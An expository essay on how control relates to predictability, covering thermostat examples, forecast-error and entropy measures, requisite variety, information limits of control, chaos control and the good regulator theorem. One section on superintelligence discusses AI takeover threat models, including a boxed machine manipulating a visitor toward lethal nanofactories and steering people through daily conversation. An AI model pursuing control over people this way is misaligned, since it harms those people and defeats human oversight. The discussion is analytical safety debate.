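# Whether control over an environment makes it more or less predictable to the controller

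## What it means for an environment to be predictable to its controller

A controller is any agent or device that acts on a system to bring about particular outcomes. Thermostats, autopilots, fishery managers and central banks are all controllers. A controller's environment is everything outside it that its actions affect or that affects its outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether controlling an environment makes it easier or harder to predict. Cyberneticists, who study regulation and communication in machines and living things, argue that control reduces uncertainty because correcting deviations narrows the range of what can happen. Writers on reflexivity, a loop in which beliefs or forecasts about a system change that system, argue that intervention alters what the controller was trying to predict and provokes responses that nobody foresaw.

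Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from the word "predictable", which can refer to several quantities that do not always increase or decrease together.

### A heated room

A room with a thermostat illustrates most of the terms. The controller is the thermostat and its boiler, and the environment is the air, the walls, the weather and the people who open windows. A disturbance is a change in the environment that would move the temperature away from the target if the controller did nothing, such as a cold front or eight guests coming to dinner. The policy is the rule the controller uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Here, the rule is to turn the boiler on below 19.8 degrees and off at 20.2. Because that rule depends on a thermometer reading, this is feedback control, also called closed-loop control. A boiler on a timer, which runs from six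 to nine however warm the room is, uses open-loop control.

Influence is how much the environment changes for a given change in the controller's actions or forecasts. Running a boiler for an hour might warm a small study by three degrees and a church hall by a tenth of a degree, so the boiler has far more influence over the study. Forecasts can also have influence where people hear them and act on them, but they have no effect on a radiator.

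A thermostat of this kind doesn't make forecasts, so suppose the room's owner, who knows the thermostat's rule, makes them. Every evening she writes down the temperature she expects at the same hour the next day.

### Forecast error, explained share and extreme errors

Forecast error is the typical distance between what the controller expects and what happens. The usual way to compute it is to square each miss, average the squares and take the square root. Explained share is the fraction of an outcome's variation that the forecasts account for:

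$$\text{explained share} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared forecast error}}{\text{variance of the outcome}}$$

Extreme errors are rare forecast errors that are much larger than usual. To count them, one picks a threshold and records how often an error exceeds it.

These can differ widely. Suppose that without heating, the room's temperature varies over the winter with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a variance of 25. The owner reads the weather forecast and knows how fast the walls cool, and her predictions explain 80% of that variance. The remaining variance is 5, so her typical error is √5, about 2.2 degrees.

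After she installs the thermostat, the standard deviation of the room's temperature drops to 0.3 degrees, all of it noise from draughts, sensor lag and the cycling of the boiler. Nothing she knows the evening before helps her predict this noise, so her explained share is zero. Her best forecast is 20 degrees every day, with an error of 0.3 degrees. The room has become about seven times more predictable if judged by forecast error, but has gone from highly predictable to completely unpredictable if judged by explained share.

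Control can also make typical errors smaller but extreme errors more common. Suppose the boiler breaks down without warning on one day in a thousand, leaving the room ten degrees colder than she forecast. In the unheated room, if errors follow a bell curve, a miss of ten degrees or more in either direction happens about once in 130,000 days. The thermostat therefore makes ten-degree misses more than a hundred times as common. The forecast error hardly reflects this change. Counting the breakdowns, it rises from 0.3 to 0.44 degrees, still far below the unheated room's 2.2, even though the breakdowns account for more than half of the mean squared error.

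Error and explanation also diverge in economic data. *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2006) compared forecasts of US inflation for 1970–1983 with forecasts for 1984–2004, using only data up to the date of each forecast. The benchmark model predicted changes in inflation from earlier changes in inflation. Its typical error four quarters ahead fell from 1.89 percentage points to 0.62. A Phillips-curve model, which adds unemployment as a predictor, had a mean squared error 12% lower than the benchmark's in the earlier period and 48% higher in the later one. Its own typical error still fell by more than half, so its forecasts became more accurate even though they no longer improved on the simpler model's.

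Stock and Watson trace this to a change in the kind of shock that hit inflation. The standard deviation of lasting shocks was near 1.5 points from the 1970s to 1983, fell to about 0.5 in the mid-1980s, and declined further after 1990, to less than 0.2 by the end of their data in 2004. Short-lived shocks stayed about the same size. This resembles the heated room, where the slow swings disappeared and the noise remained. However, improvement over a benchmark is related to explained share but is not the same quantity, and the sampling error in such comparisons is large. Stock and Watson also don't attribute the statistical change to the central bank or anyone else, so the case shows that the two measures can diverge in practice, but not that control caused the divergence.

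### Which forecast, and how far ahead

The owner's forecast of 20 degrees assumes that the thermostat stays on. It is a policy-conditional forecast: a forecast of what will happen given that the controller follows a stated policy. An unconditional forecast also has to allow for the policy changing. Say there is one chance in ten that a lodger will switch the heating off tomorrow, and that the room would then average ten degrees lower, with the old error of 2.2. The best single forecast is now 19 degrees, a temperature the room will almost certainly not have, and the typical error is 3.1 degrees. A standard identity separates the two sources of uncertainty, writing $Y$ for the temperature and $\pi$ for the policy:

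$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \pi)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid \pi])$$

The left side is about 9.6 squared degrees, of which 0.6 comes from uncertainty within each policy and 9 from uncertainty about which policy will apply. Taking the policy as given therefore reduces the forecaster's expected squared error from 9.6 to 0.6.

Predictability also depends on who is forecasting. Suppose the owner programs the thermostat for 16 degrees half the time and 20 the other half. A visitor who does not know the schedule sees the temperature swing two degrees either side of its average, while the owner's forecasts explain about 98% of the variance because she knows the schedule. Control reduces the share of variance explained to zero only when the target is constant, and it can bring that share close to one when the target follows a plan the forecaster knows.

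Which of the two rooms is easier to predict can depend on the horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast reaches. Over ten minutes, an unheated room may drift by only a tenth of a degree, so repeating the current reading is very accurate. If the noise in the heated room changes from minute to minute, the same forecast there misses by 0.3 degrees or more, so the heated room is harder to predict. A day ahead, the heated room is much easier to predict. Three weeks ahead, weather forecasts help little and the error for the unheated room climbs towards the full 5 degrees, while the error for the heated room stays at 0.3, provided the thermostat is still there and still set to 20. Ten years ahead, most of the uncertainty is about whether that condition will hold.

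The forecast horizon mattered for inflation too. After 1984, Stock and Watson's unemployment model was still slightly more accurate than the benchmark one quarter ahead, but eight quarters ahead its mean squared error was 78% larger than the benchmark's.

### Uncertainty in bits

Degrees work for temperatures. Many outcomes have no distance between them: which party wins, which species takes over a lake. For these, information theory offers entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain an outcome is. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

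$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the amount of uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0.

Mutual information is how many bits of uncertainty about one quantity disappear when one learns another: $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, where the last term is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and an assistant calls out the result, wrongly one time in a hundred. On average, each call provides 0.919 bits of information about the toss and leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so the information lost is about 8%, even though only 1% of the calls are wrong. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explains why the two percentages differ, using an equivalent case from Claude Shannon, the founder of information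 theory, in which a wire carries zeros and ones. If the wire is cut and the recipient tosses a coin to invent the message, about half the symbols will be right even though no information has arrived.

With the two-headed coin, the entropy is zero, and so is the mutual information between the toss and the call, because there is no uncertainty for the call to remove. The thermostat is a more complex version of the same case. The uncertainty that remains after the call corresponds to forecast error, the mutual information corresponds to explained share, and both are zero when the outcome is fixed. Entropy doesn't measure the size of errors, however, so extreme errors need to be counted separately. A boiler that fails one day in a thousand adds about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the heating works, whether a failure lowers the temperature by one degree or bursts the pipes.

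### Two views, and what each of them measures

The classic statement of the cybernetic view is in the same book by Ashby, an English psychiatrist. He uses "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states a thing can take, or the logarithm of that number. A regulator blocks variety from passing from disturbances to the variables that an organism must keep within limits to survive. In one of his examples, two water baths are tested for a day against similar disturbances, and the better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no clue to what hot or cold things went into it. Likewise, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn could not tell what the weather was like. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, how much a regulator can block depends on the variety of its own responses. Perfect regulation would also bring complete control. Whoever set the target could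 get any feasible sequence of outcomes despite the disturbances, and so could predict the outcomes from the choice of target.

The opposing view comes from sociology and finance. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, pointed out that public predictions become part of the situation they describe. Forecasts of the return of Halley's comet don't affect its orbit, but a false rumour of insolvency can make a sound bank fail. Some other predictions prevent the outcome they predict. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several later names for the idea, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". George Soros, an investor who had studied under Popper, turned it into a general thesis about human affairs and published his first book on the subject in 1987. *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (Soros, 2014) argues that people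 try both to understand their situation and to change it in their favour, and that these activities interfere because people's actions change the facts they are trying to understand. Soros concludes that reflexivity adds uncertainty both to people's views and to events, and that outcomes are unlikely to match expectations.

These views often concern different quantities, so they are less directly opposed than they look. Ashby measures the spread of a chosen outcome while disturbances vary and the policy stays fixed. His water-bath trial involves no forecasts. Soros considers the gap between what participants expected and what happened, across the whole course of events and as policies change. A currency could hold steady for years, which is successful regulation by Ashby's measure, and then collapse, surprising everyone who had relied on it.

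Whether an environment counts as predictable depends as much on the variable chosen as on the measure. Ashby gives the example of a searchlight tracking an aircraft. Its angle to the ground changes constantly while its angle to the aircraft stays at zero, so one can truthfully call it either varying or constant. Similarly, the temperature in the heated room barely moves, but the boiler's fuel use rises and falls with the weather, so a steady temperature may do little to help the owner forecast the gas bill.

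Merton's bank shows that reflexivity need not produce large forecast errors, since whoever predicted the collapse was right, even though the prediction helped to cause it. Soros's pessimism therefore needs a further premise, which he calls fallibility. This is the claim that in any situation with thinking participants, their overall view of it is biased, inconsistent or both. Soros names fallibility, not reflexivity, as the key source of the uncertainty in human affairs that nobody can assign probabilities to.

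Soros makes no claim about environments without thinking participants, so a water-bath is no counterexample to him. Both accounts do cover people. Ashby extends his to the skilled earner whose family gets through hard times without noticing them, and in principle to a dictator ruling a country. Testing the two claims against each other in such a case would require forecasts written down in advance for a named outcome, policy and horizon, which neither author offers. Soros does report that his framework helped him anticipate the financial crisis of 2008. If so, that is some evidence that a participant who allows for the loop can predict better than one who ignores it, but a single success of this kind does not provide a forecast error, an explained share or a count of the large misses.

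## How feedback removes uncertainty

Imagine a quantity that moves at every step by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. This is a random walk. The variances of independent steps add up, so after 100 steps the position has a variance of 100, and anyone who forecasts it at the start will typically miss by 10. Now let a controller observe the position at every step and push it back by exactly that amount. With $x_t$ for the position, $u_t$ for the push and $w_t$ for the random step,

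$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = -x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{t+1} = w_t$$

Only the latest random step remains, so the forecast error is 1 at every horizon. Control doesn't reduce the error one step ahead, but it reduces the error a hundred steps ahead to a tenth of what it would be without control.

To do this, the controller only has to measure the random steps promptly and accurately, not forecast them. If it acts once every 25 steps, the error climbs to 5 before each correction. If its sensor adds noise, also with a standard deviation of 1, cancelling each reading in full feeds that noise into the position and raises the error to 1.41. Cancelling 62% of each reading reduces the error to 1.27, the lowest any policy can achieve with that sensor.

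### When short forecasts can replace long ones

People who complain that nobody can forecast the distant future often assume that they need such forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, examined that assumption with a model of a decision-maker who can change her mind. In each period $n$ she sets some activity at a level $X_n$, such as a tax rate or a stock of flood defences. The best level for that period, $\theta_n$, depends on a world she cannot influence. Her loss is

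$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X_n-\theta_n)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\,(X_n-X_{n-1})^2$$

where the first term is the cost of being badly adapted and the second is the cost of adjusting. Every period she receives fresh forecasts for all future dates, and the model lets the accuracy of one-period forecasts, two-period forecasts and so on vary separately.

If adjustment is free ($\alpha = 0$), she needs only the forecast for the coming period, because she can reset $X$ every period. Long-range forecasts become useful when adjustment is costly, because the cost rises with the square of the change. Moving ten units at once costs $50\alpha$, while ten moves of one unit cost $5\alpha$ in total, so she can reduce the cost by foreseeing a large change and starting early. But Millner and Heyen found that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy when adjustment costs, long-run uncertainty and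 the weight on the future are all large. The working version of *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2018) also describes an earlier renewable-resource model by Costello and colleagues, in which forecasts more than one step ahead had no value to the manager.

The model assumes that the best levels in different periods are independent, so a forecast for one date gives no information about any other. This assumption makes it possible to isolate the effect of each lead time, but few real series satisfy it. The result also fails for irreversible decisions. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot switch two months later if the rain doesn't come.

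Feedback lets Millner and Heyen's decision-maker keep the gap between her activity and the world small, but the world stays as unpredictable as it was. In the random walk, by contrast, feedback made the position itself predictable.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Both cases assume that the controller can make any correction. Ashby's law of requisite variety covers controllers with a limited set of responses. Suppose a gust pushes a boat between 0 and 5 degrees off course, always to the same side, and the helmsman has three rudder settings, which bring the boat back by 0, 2 or 4 degrees. He feels the gust before he chooses a setting. The table gives the boat's final deviation in degrees.

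| Gust pushes by | Rudder brings back 0 | Rudder brings back 2 | Rudder brings back 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

No number appears twice in the same column, because the same rudder setting leaves the boat on a different heading under each gust. To finish on a particular heading, the helmsman can use each setting for only one gust, so three settings can handle only three gusts. With three settings, six gusts lead to at least 6/3 = 2 headings. He can reach that minimum by using the first setting for gusts of 0 and 1, the second for 2 and 3, and the third for 4 and 5, which always leaves the boat either on course or one degree off.

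In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction: log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit. The entropy form takes a few more steps. With $D$ for the disturbance, $R$ for the response and $O$ for the outcome,

$$H(O) \;\ge\; H(O \mid R) \;=\; H(D \mid R) \;=\; H(D) - I(D;R) \;\ge\; H(D) - H(R)$$

The first step holds because learning the rudder setting cannot, on average, make someone less certain of the final heading. The second holds because, once the setting is known, the gust and the heading determine each other. The third follows from the definition of mutual information. The last holds because the information the setting carries about the gust cannot exceed the setting's own entropy. If the six gusts are equally likely, they have 2.58 bits of entropy. The helmsman's three settings remove 1.58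 bits, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty about the heading.

Varied responses remove uncertainty only if they match the disturbances. A helmsman who swings the rudder at random among the three settings varies his responses just as much, but they carry no information about the gust, so the boat's course is at least as uncertain as if he had lashed the rudder in place.

The law depends on the assumption that different disturbances, met with the same response, lead to different outcomes. A heavy keel breaks that assumption by damping small gusts so that several of them end on the same heading, and the boat then needs less steering than the formula demands. The law also assumes a fixed list of disturbances, so a rogue wave that is not in the table falls outside it. And it sets only a minimum. Three rudder settings that all push the boat further off course satisfy the count and are useless. (The later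 good regulator theorem, about whether a regulator must contain a model of the system, is a separate claim.)

### At most one bit removed per bit observed

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, a physics letter from 2000, gives a more general ceiling that also allows for systems like the boat with the heavy keel. Let $X$ be the state of the system before the controller acts, $X'$ the state afterwards and $C$ the controller's setting. The entropy that control removes is $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$. For a feedback controller,

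$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The first term on the right is the most entropy the controller could remove with any available action without observing the system. A handbrake brings a car to rest whatever its speed, so it removes a lot of entropy. The second term is the information the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit of this information lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could have without observing.

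Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* derives the bound by treating a feedback controller, once it has taken its reading, as an open-loop controller that starts with the lower uncertainty $H(X \mid C)$ instead of $H(X)$. It can then remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, so the final entropy is at least $H(X \mid C) - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$. Subtracting this from $H(X)$ gives the bound.

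The running example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Engineers call this a controlled-NOT gate. If the state is as uncertain as a fair coin, it has 1 bit of entropy, and no policy can reduce that without observing the state, because turning over an unseen coin leaves it just as random. A controller with a perfect sensor observes that 1 bit and removes it by leaving a 0 alone and flipping a 1, so the state always ends at 0.

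If the sensor errs 10% of the time, the controller makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, leaving the state at 1 instead of 0. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the information the sensor provided. If the sensor errs half the time, it provides no information and the controller removes no entropy. If the sensor is always wrong, the controller removes as much entropy as it would with a perfect sensor, because the state always ends at 1 instead of the intended 0 and is therefore completely predictable.

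The bound is a maximum, and a controller can fall far short of it. Suppose a binary state is already 0 with probability 0.9, which gives it an entropy of 0.47 bits. The controller flips the state whenever a sensor reads 1, but the sensor errs 20% of the time. The sensor provides about 0.1 bits of information about the state, yet the state now ends at 1 whenever the sensor errs. Its entropy rises to 0.72 bits, so it would have been more predictable without the controller.

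A noisy actuator can have the same effect. Touchette and Lloyd sort actions by what they do to the possible states. One-to-one actions, such as the flip, preserve entropy, and many-to-one actions, such as the handbrake, reduce it. One-to-many actions, where the same command in the same state can have several results, can increase it. If the state is known to be 0 and every command misfires one time in ten, any command raises the entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits. Touchette and Lloyd define control loss as the uncertainty about the resulting state that remains when the controller knows both the starting state and its own action. They prove that this loss cannot exceed the entropy of the actuator's noise.

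Touchette and Lloyd also distinguish knowing an outcome given one's own action from narrowing the range of outcomes. Suppose the state is certainly 0, and the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to flip it. After the toss, the controller knows what the final state will be, so $H(X' \mid C) = 0$, but the entropy of the state has risen from zero to $H(X') = 1$ bit. Touchette and Lloyd count only a fall in $H(X')$ as control, because that reduces the uncertainty for every observer, including those who cannot see the controller's action.

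A perfect sensor tells the controller the present state even without an actuator. Adding an actuator lets the controller predict that any number of future readings will be 0 before taking them.

### Systems that amplify their own deviations

In the random walk, old deviations persist but do not grow. A broom balanced on a fingertip, however, falls faster the further it tips. The controller of a system like the broom must receive information at or above a minimum rate.

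Suppose a deviation doubles at each step, and a random disturbance then widens its possible range by 0.1. Just before the sensor reports, the controller knows only that the deviation lies in an interval of width $W$. If the sensor sends one bit, the controller learns which half of the interval contains the deviation and moves the centre of that half to the target. The remaining width, $W/2$, doubles back to $W$ and the disturbance adds 0.1, so the uncertainty grows by 0.1 at every step. With two bits per step, the controller learns which quarter contains the deviation, so $W$ becomes $W/2 + 0.1$ and settles at 0.2. With three bits, it settles at about 0.13. More bits cannot bring $W$ below 0.1, because the latest disturbance always adds that much.

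By the data-rate theorem, if deviations multiply by a factor $a$ greater than 1 at each step, the controller needs more than $\log_2 a$ bits per step to stabilise the system. For deviations that double, this is more than 1 bit. If the system is unstable in several directions, the requirements add up. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) gives the continuous-time version, in which the information rate must exceed the sum of the system's positive growth rates. Below the threshold, no policy can stabilise the system.

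Leighton and colleagues point out that the theorem leaves a good deal unanswered. It gives the rate needed to prevent a runaway, but not the rate needed to hold the system within a chosen range. It also has no useful bound to offer for stable systems with random noise, such as most of those in living cells. Their own result covers both. Imagine switching the controller off and measuring how fast the system's entropy begins to rise at that instant. They call this the passive entropy rate, $\dot S_p$, and prove that the information rate $\dot I$ from system to controller must be at least as large:

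$$\dot I \;\ge\; \dot S_p$$

One of their examples is a bit that flips at random at a rate $\gamma$, while the controller tries to keep it at 0. To hold it there a fraction $\rho$ of the time, the controller needs at least

$$\dot I \;\ge\; (2\rho - 1)\,\gamma \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

in natural units, where one unit is 1.44 bits. Over the average time between random flips, this comes to 0.5 bits for 70% reliability, 2.5 bits for 90% and 6.5 bits for 99%. It has no upper limit as reliability approaches 100%, so on a system that keeps receiving shocks, complete predictability would take an infinite flow of information. For something that diffuses like the random walk, the minimum rate is inversely proportional to the variance the controller tolerates, and halving the typical error takes four times the information.

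Leighton and colleagues show that at 70% reliability, the controller that uses the least information corrects a wrong bit but also sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong state, at 0.43 times the natural flip rate. It behaves like the uncontrolled system run backwards in time. To avoid these mistakes entirely, it would have to observe the bit more closely.

The bound also shows an asymmetry between removing uncertainty and adding it. If the goal is to spread the outcomes more widely than they would on their own, the passive entropy rate can be negative, and the controller may need no information.

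### Steering a chaotic system

Chaotic systems follow exact rules, but tiny differences in their starting state grow exponentially until they dominate the outcome. Doubling the precision of the first measurement extends the useful forecast only by the time an error takes to double. Such a system can still be controllable, even though it is hard to forecast.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, three physicists, published a method in 1990 that works on some of them. A chaotic system keeps passing near states in which it would stay forever if nothing disturbed it, much as a pencil would if it stood exactly on its point. Their method waits until the system comes close to one of these states and then makes small adjustments to hold it there. Touchette and Lloyd tried this on the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, in which each value follows from the last by

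$$x_{n+1} = r\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

With $r = 3.7825$, the values jump around irregularly between 0 and 1, but a value of exactly 0.7356 would repeat forever. Near that point, each step multiplies the deviation from it by −1.78, so the value swings from side to side in widening jumps. The controller waits until the value is between 0.725 and 0.745, then adds seven times the deviation to $r$, which changes $r$ by at most about 2%. The multiplier becomes −0.42, so a deviation of 0.01 shrinks to 0.004 at the next step instead of growing to 0.018, and after a few steps the value hardly moves. In the simulation, control started at step 50 and stopped at step 150, and the irregular jumps then returned immediately.

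The entropy bound applies here too. Averaged over the whole chaotic motion at this setting, uncertainty grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step, so the bound implies that the controller cannot confine the value to an interval narrower than 1.5 times its sensor's resolution. Touchette and Lloyd checked this with about 10,000 simulated trajectories at each of several settings, and the results lay just above the predicted minimum. They also showed that if every available action stretches uncertainty, a controller that does not observe the state cannot stabilise it and only disturbs it further.

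Blind control can still work when some of the available actions change the system so that it stops stretching. A pendulum will stand upside down without a sensor if its pivot vibrates fast enough. In *Chaos suppression via adaptive feedback control of intermittency*, Yahyavi, Gholizadeh and colleagues (2026) let a system's control parameter change over time according to a separate rule. They call this feedback, but the parameter in their equations does not depend on the system's state, so it is open-loop control in the sense used here. In their calculations, chaotic motion became regular both in simple maps and in a model of three gas bubbles driven by ultrasound.

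The logistic map has one variable and an adjustable parameter that acts on it directly. Yahyavi and colleagues note that the method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke requires someone to find the unstable states, monitor the system in real time and make each adjustment at a precise moment, which limits its use in complex or poorly understood systems. Turbulent fluids are hard to control because a very large number of variables interact. Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022), in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems*, report that many strategies for controlling turbulence use linear approximations, which critics consider inadequate for such a nonlinear phenomenon. They add that the nonlinear alternatives often need too much computation to be practical.

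### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

These results bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos would limit the predictions of even a machine with unlimited thinking power, as long as it had to obey the laws of physics. No instrument measures with perfect precision, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Chaos can enlarge that uncertainty until it affects things people care about, and more thinking cannot recover the lost information. The paper's standard example is weather, where simulations do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the historical climate of the place.

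They argue that intelligence is much less useful where it cannot improve predictions and the plans based on them. If some human behaviour is chaotic in this way, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over people. They acknowledge that the averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not, and that it is unclear how much chaos in single neurons affects what a whole brain does.

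Critics mostly accept that chaos limits forecasting but reject the inference that it limits power. They argue that a controller often does not need to forecast a chaotic system, because it can steer the system, avoid its chaotic parts or rebuild it. Some add that the argument would also rule out long, complicated human plans, which people carry out despite facing the same chaos with less intelligence.

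AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists planning a shot in pinball among the tasks that no intelligence could do well once the ball bounces more than a few times. The geometry supports this. If a ball bounces between round bumpers with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies an error in its path by at least five. An initial error the width of an atom therefore grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, enough for the ball to miss a bumper altogether.

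But a factor of five is only 2.3 bits, so by the data-rate theorem a controller that could nudge the ball between bounces would need just over 2.3 bits per bounce to keep it on a chosen path. Forecasting twelve bounces from the launch takes about 28 bits, all in one impossibly fine measurement. Steering the ball through twelve bounces takes about the same total, but feedback spreads it over twelve rough measurements that an ordinary camera could make.

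Good human players instead trap the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that bring it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. AI Impacts grants that a machine could beat humans in this way, or by reacting faster.

The critics are right that a limit on forecasting is not in itself a limit on control, but their reply depends on the controller being able to observe and act throughout, faster than the errors grow. AI Impacts also describes a kind of plan that lacks this feedback. In stories about superintelligence, a machine locked in a box says one sentence to a visitor, which slightly changes the visitor's tone of voice in a later conversation. That change sets off a chain of events that ends with someone building nanofactories (hypothetical machines that assemble things molecule by molecule) that can kill everyone. A machine that cannot see or adjust the later events is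 using open-loop control, and it would need all the information at the start. Heninger and Johnson's argument holds against that plan, but it is much weaker against a machine that talks to the same person every day and can respond to each answer.

### Weather as a test of the reply

Critics of the chaos argument like to quote the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to start computer weather forecasting: "What we cannot predict, we shall control." This wording is probably a paraphrase, and the remark rests on the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection, in a 1988 book, of a talk von Neumann gave in about 1950. By Dyson's account, von Neumann expected computers to predict the stable processes in the atmosphere and people to control the unstable ones with small pushes in the right places. Dyson told the story as an example of a mistake. He thought that chaotic motion is generally neither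 predictable nor controllable, because a small push only turns one chaotic motion into another.

Dyson has so far been closer to the truth about weather. AI Impacts claims only that weather is partially controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, and that anyone trying to control it would have to adjust their inputs daily as the uncertainty grew. Between 1962 and 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide. Some of the storms did weaken, but researchers later found that unseeded hurricanes go through similar changes, so the project never showed that seeding worked. More generally, a controller can't easily tell whether an intervention had any effect when nobody can forecast what the system would have done without it.

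The atmosphere's sensitivity to small disturbances doesn't make up for the weakness of human tools. Even if a butterfly can cause a storm, an operator can't necessarily prevent one with a well-placed fan. Suppose the fan shifts the state of the atmosphere by an amount $u$, while the operator's knowledge of that state is off by $e$. Chaos enlarges both at about the same rate, so a week later their ratio is still about $u/e$. The operator can control the result only if $u$ was larger than $e$ when the fan was switched on. To use a push as small as a butterfly's deliberately, the operator would need to know the state of the whole atmosphere with an error smaller than that push.

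The failure to control weather doesn't show that chaos rules out control, because the instruments are sparse, the available pushes are weak, and the atmosphere has many unstable directions. Whether a system can be controlled instead of predicted depends on its sensors and actuators, and has to be checked for each system. Intelligence might help to design better sensors and actuators, but it cannot replace them.

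People cannot steer a hurricane, but a few days' forecast is enough for them to move out of its way. According to the AEA, predictions of a hurricane's track 72 hours ahead are now more accurate than 24-hour predictions were forty years earlier. As in Millner and Heyen's model, the storm remains as unpredictable as before at long range, but people can control how many of them are in its path.

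## Whether a good controller must be able to predict

The controller that cancelled the random walk in the previous section never made a forecast, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound relates control to information about the present state, not the future one. Yet a slogan in cybernetics is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If "model" means something that can forecast, then any controller able to steady an environment already has what it needs to predict it. Several theorems come close to this conclusion, but they define "model" differently and differ in how capable the controller must be for them to apply.

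### The good regulator theorem

The slogan comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), which Ashby wrote with the engineer Roger Conant. The paper considers a system whose states $s$ occur with fixed probabilities. The regulator meets each state with a response $r$, which it may choose at random, and the state and response together determine an outcome $z$. A regulator is optimal if no other policy gives the outcomes a lower entropy $H(Z)$. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator gives each state exactly one response, so a mapping $h: S \to R$ describes its behavior.

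The proof begins with a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two responses with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy. For example, a shift from 50% each to 60% and 40% lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97. An optimal regulator can't lower the entropy any further, so all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It may still choose at random among those responses, but this has no effect on the outcome, and the "simplest" optimal regulator uses only one response in each state.

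For the helmsman with three rudder settings, $h$ is the list of which setting to use for each gust. He is a model of the wind, in the theorem's sense, if he follows that list.

Conant and Ashby concluded from this that the designer of a regulator must build a model, which had been optional before. They also concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates well and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. They conceded that a regulator can be optimal without being a model if it is more complicated than it needs to be.

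### A list of responses is not a forecast

The helmsman's list doesn't show which gusts are common, which gusts tend to follow which, or where the boat would end up under a different setting. Someone who had the list could copy his steering but couldn't forecast the wind. Even a constant function satisfies the theorem. For example, a regulator that stops cars by pulling the handbrake gives every state the same response.

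John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that a regulator that simply passes on its input would also count as a model. He also objected that Conant and Ashby's mathematics lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. A later post, *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022), called the main theorem correct but trivial. The proof remains valid despite these objections, but they show that the word "model" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests much more than a mapping from states to responses.

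Conant and Ashby's discussion of prediction has little to do with their theorem. They distinguished regulators that react to an error from regulators that react to its cause. If a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already signalled the cold. A regulator that waits for the error cannot reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, while one that senses the cause can do so in principle. The random walk kept its latest step because its controller also waited for the error. Some anticipation therefore improves control, but only over the delay between a disturbance and its effect, and the cow can manage this by sensing the cold through its skin, without forecasting the weather.

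### When a memory has to hold a forecast

Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages. In the first, he hid the state from the regulator, gave it only a reading $X$, and replaced low entropy with the more usual aim of maximising expected utility. The best response then depends on the reading only through the probabilities it implies for each state, written $P(S \mid X)$. A regulator that responds optimally is therefore equivalent to one that calculates those probabilities, discards the reading and acts on the probabilities alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) treats a similar setting in which the state and the response may not fully determine the outcome. Equivalence is still a weak result, because a regulator could produce the same responses without calculating any probabilities, by looking up each reading in a table that someone else worked out in advance.

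Wentworth's second stage gives conditions under which the regulator must contain the probabilities. The information now arrives in two parts, and the regulator has to keep something from the first part to use with the second. For example, a harbour master studies the sky in the evening, leaves one note for the night watch and goes to bed. During the night, an order arrives that sets the loss from waiting and the loss from meeting a storm at sea. The watch should sail if the chance of a storm is below the first loss divided by the second.

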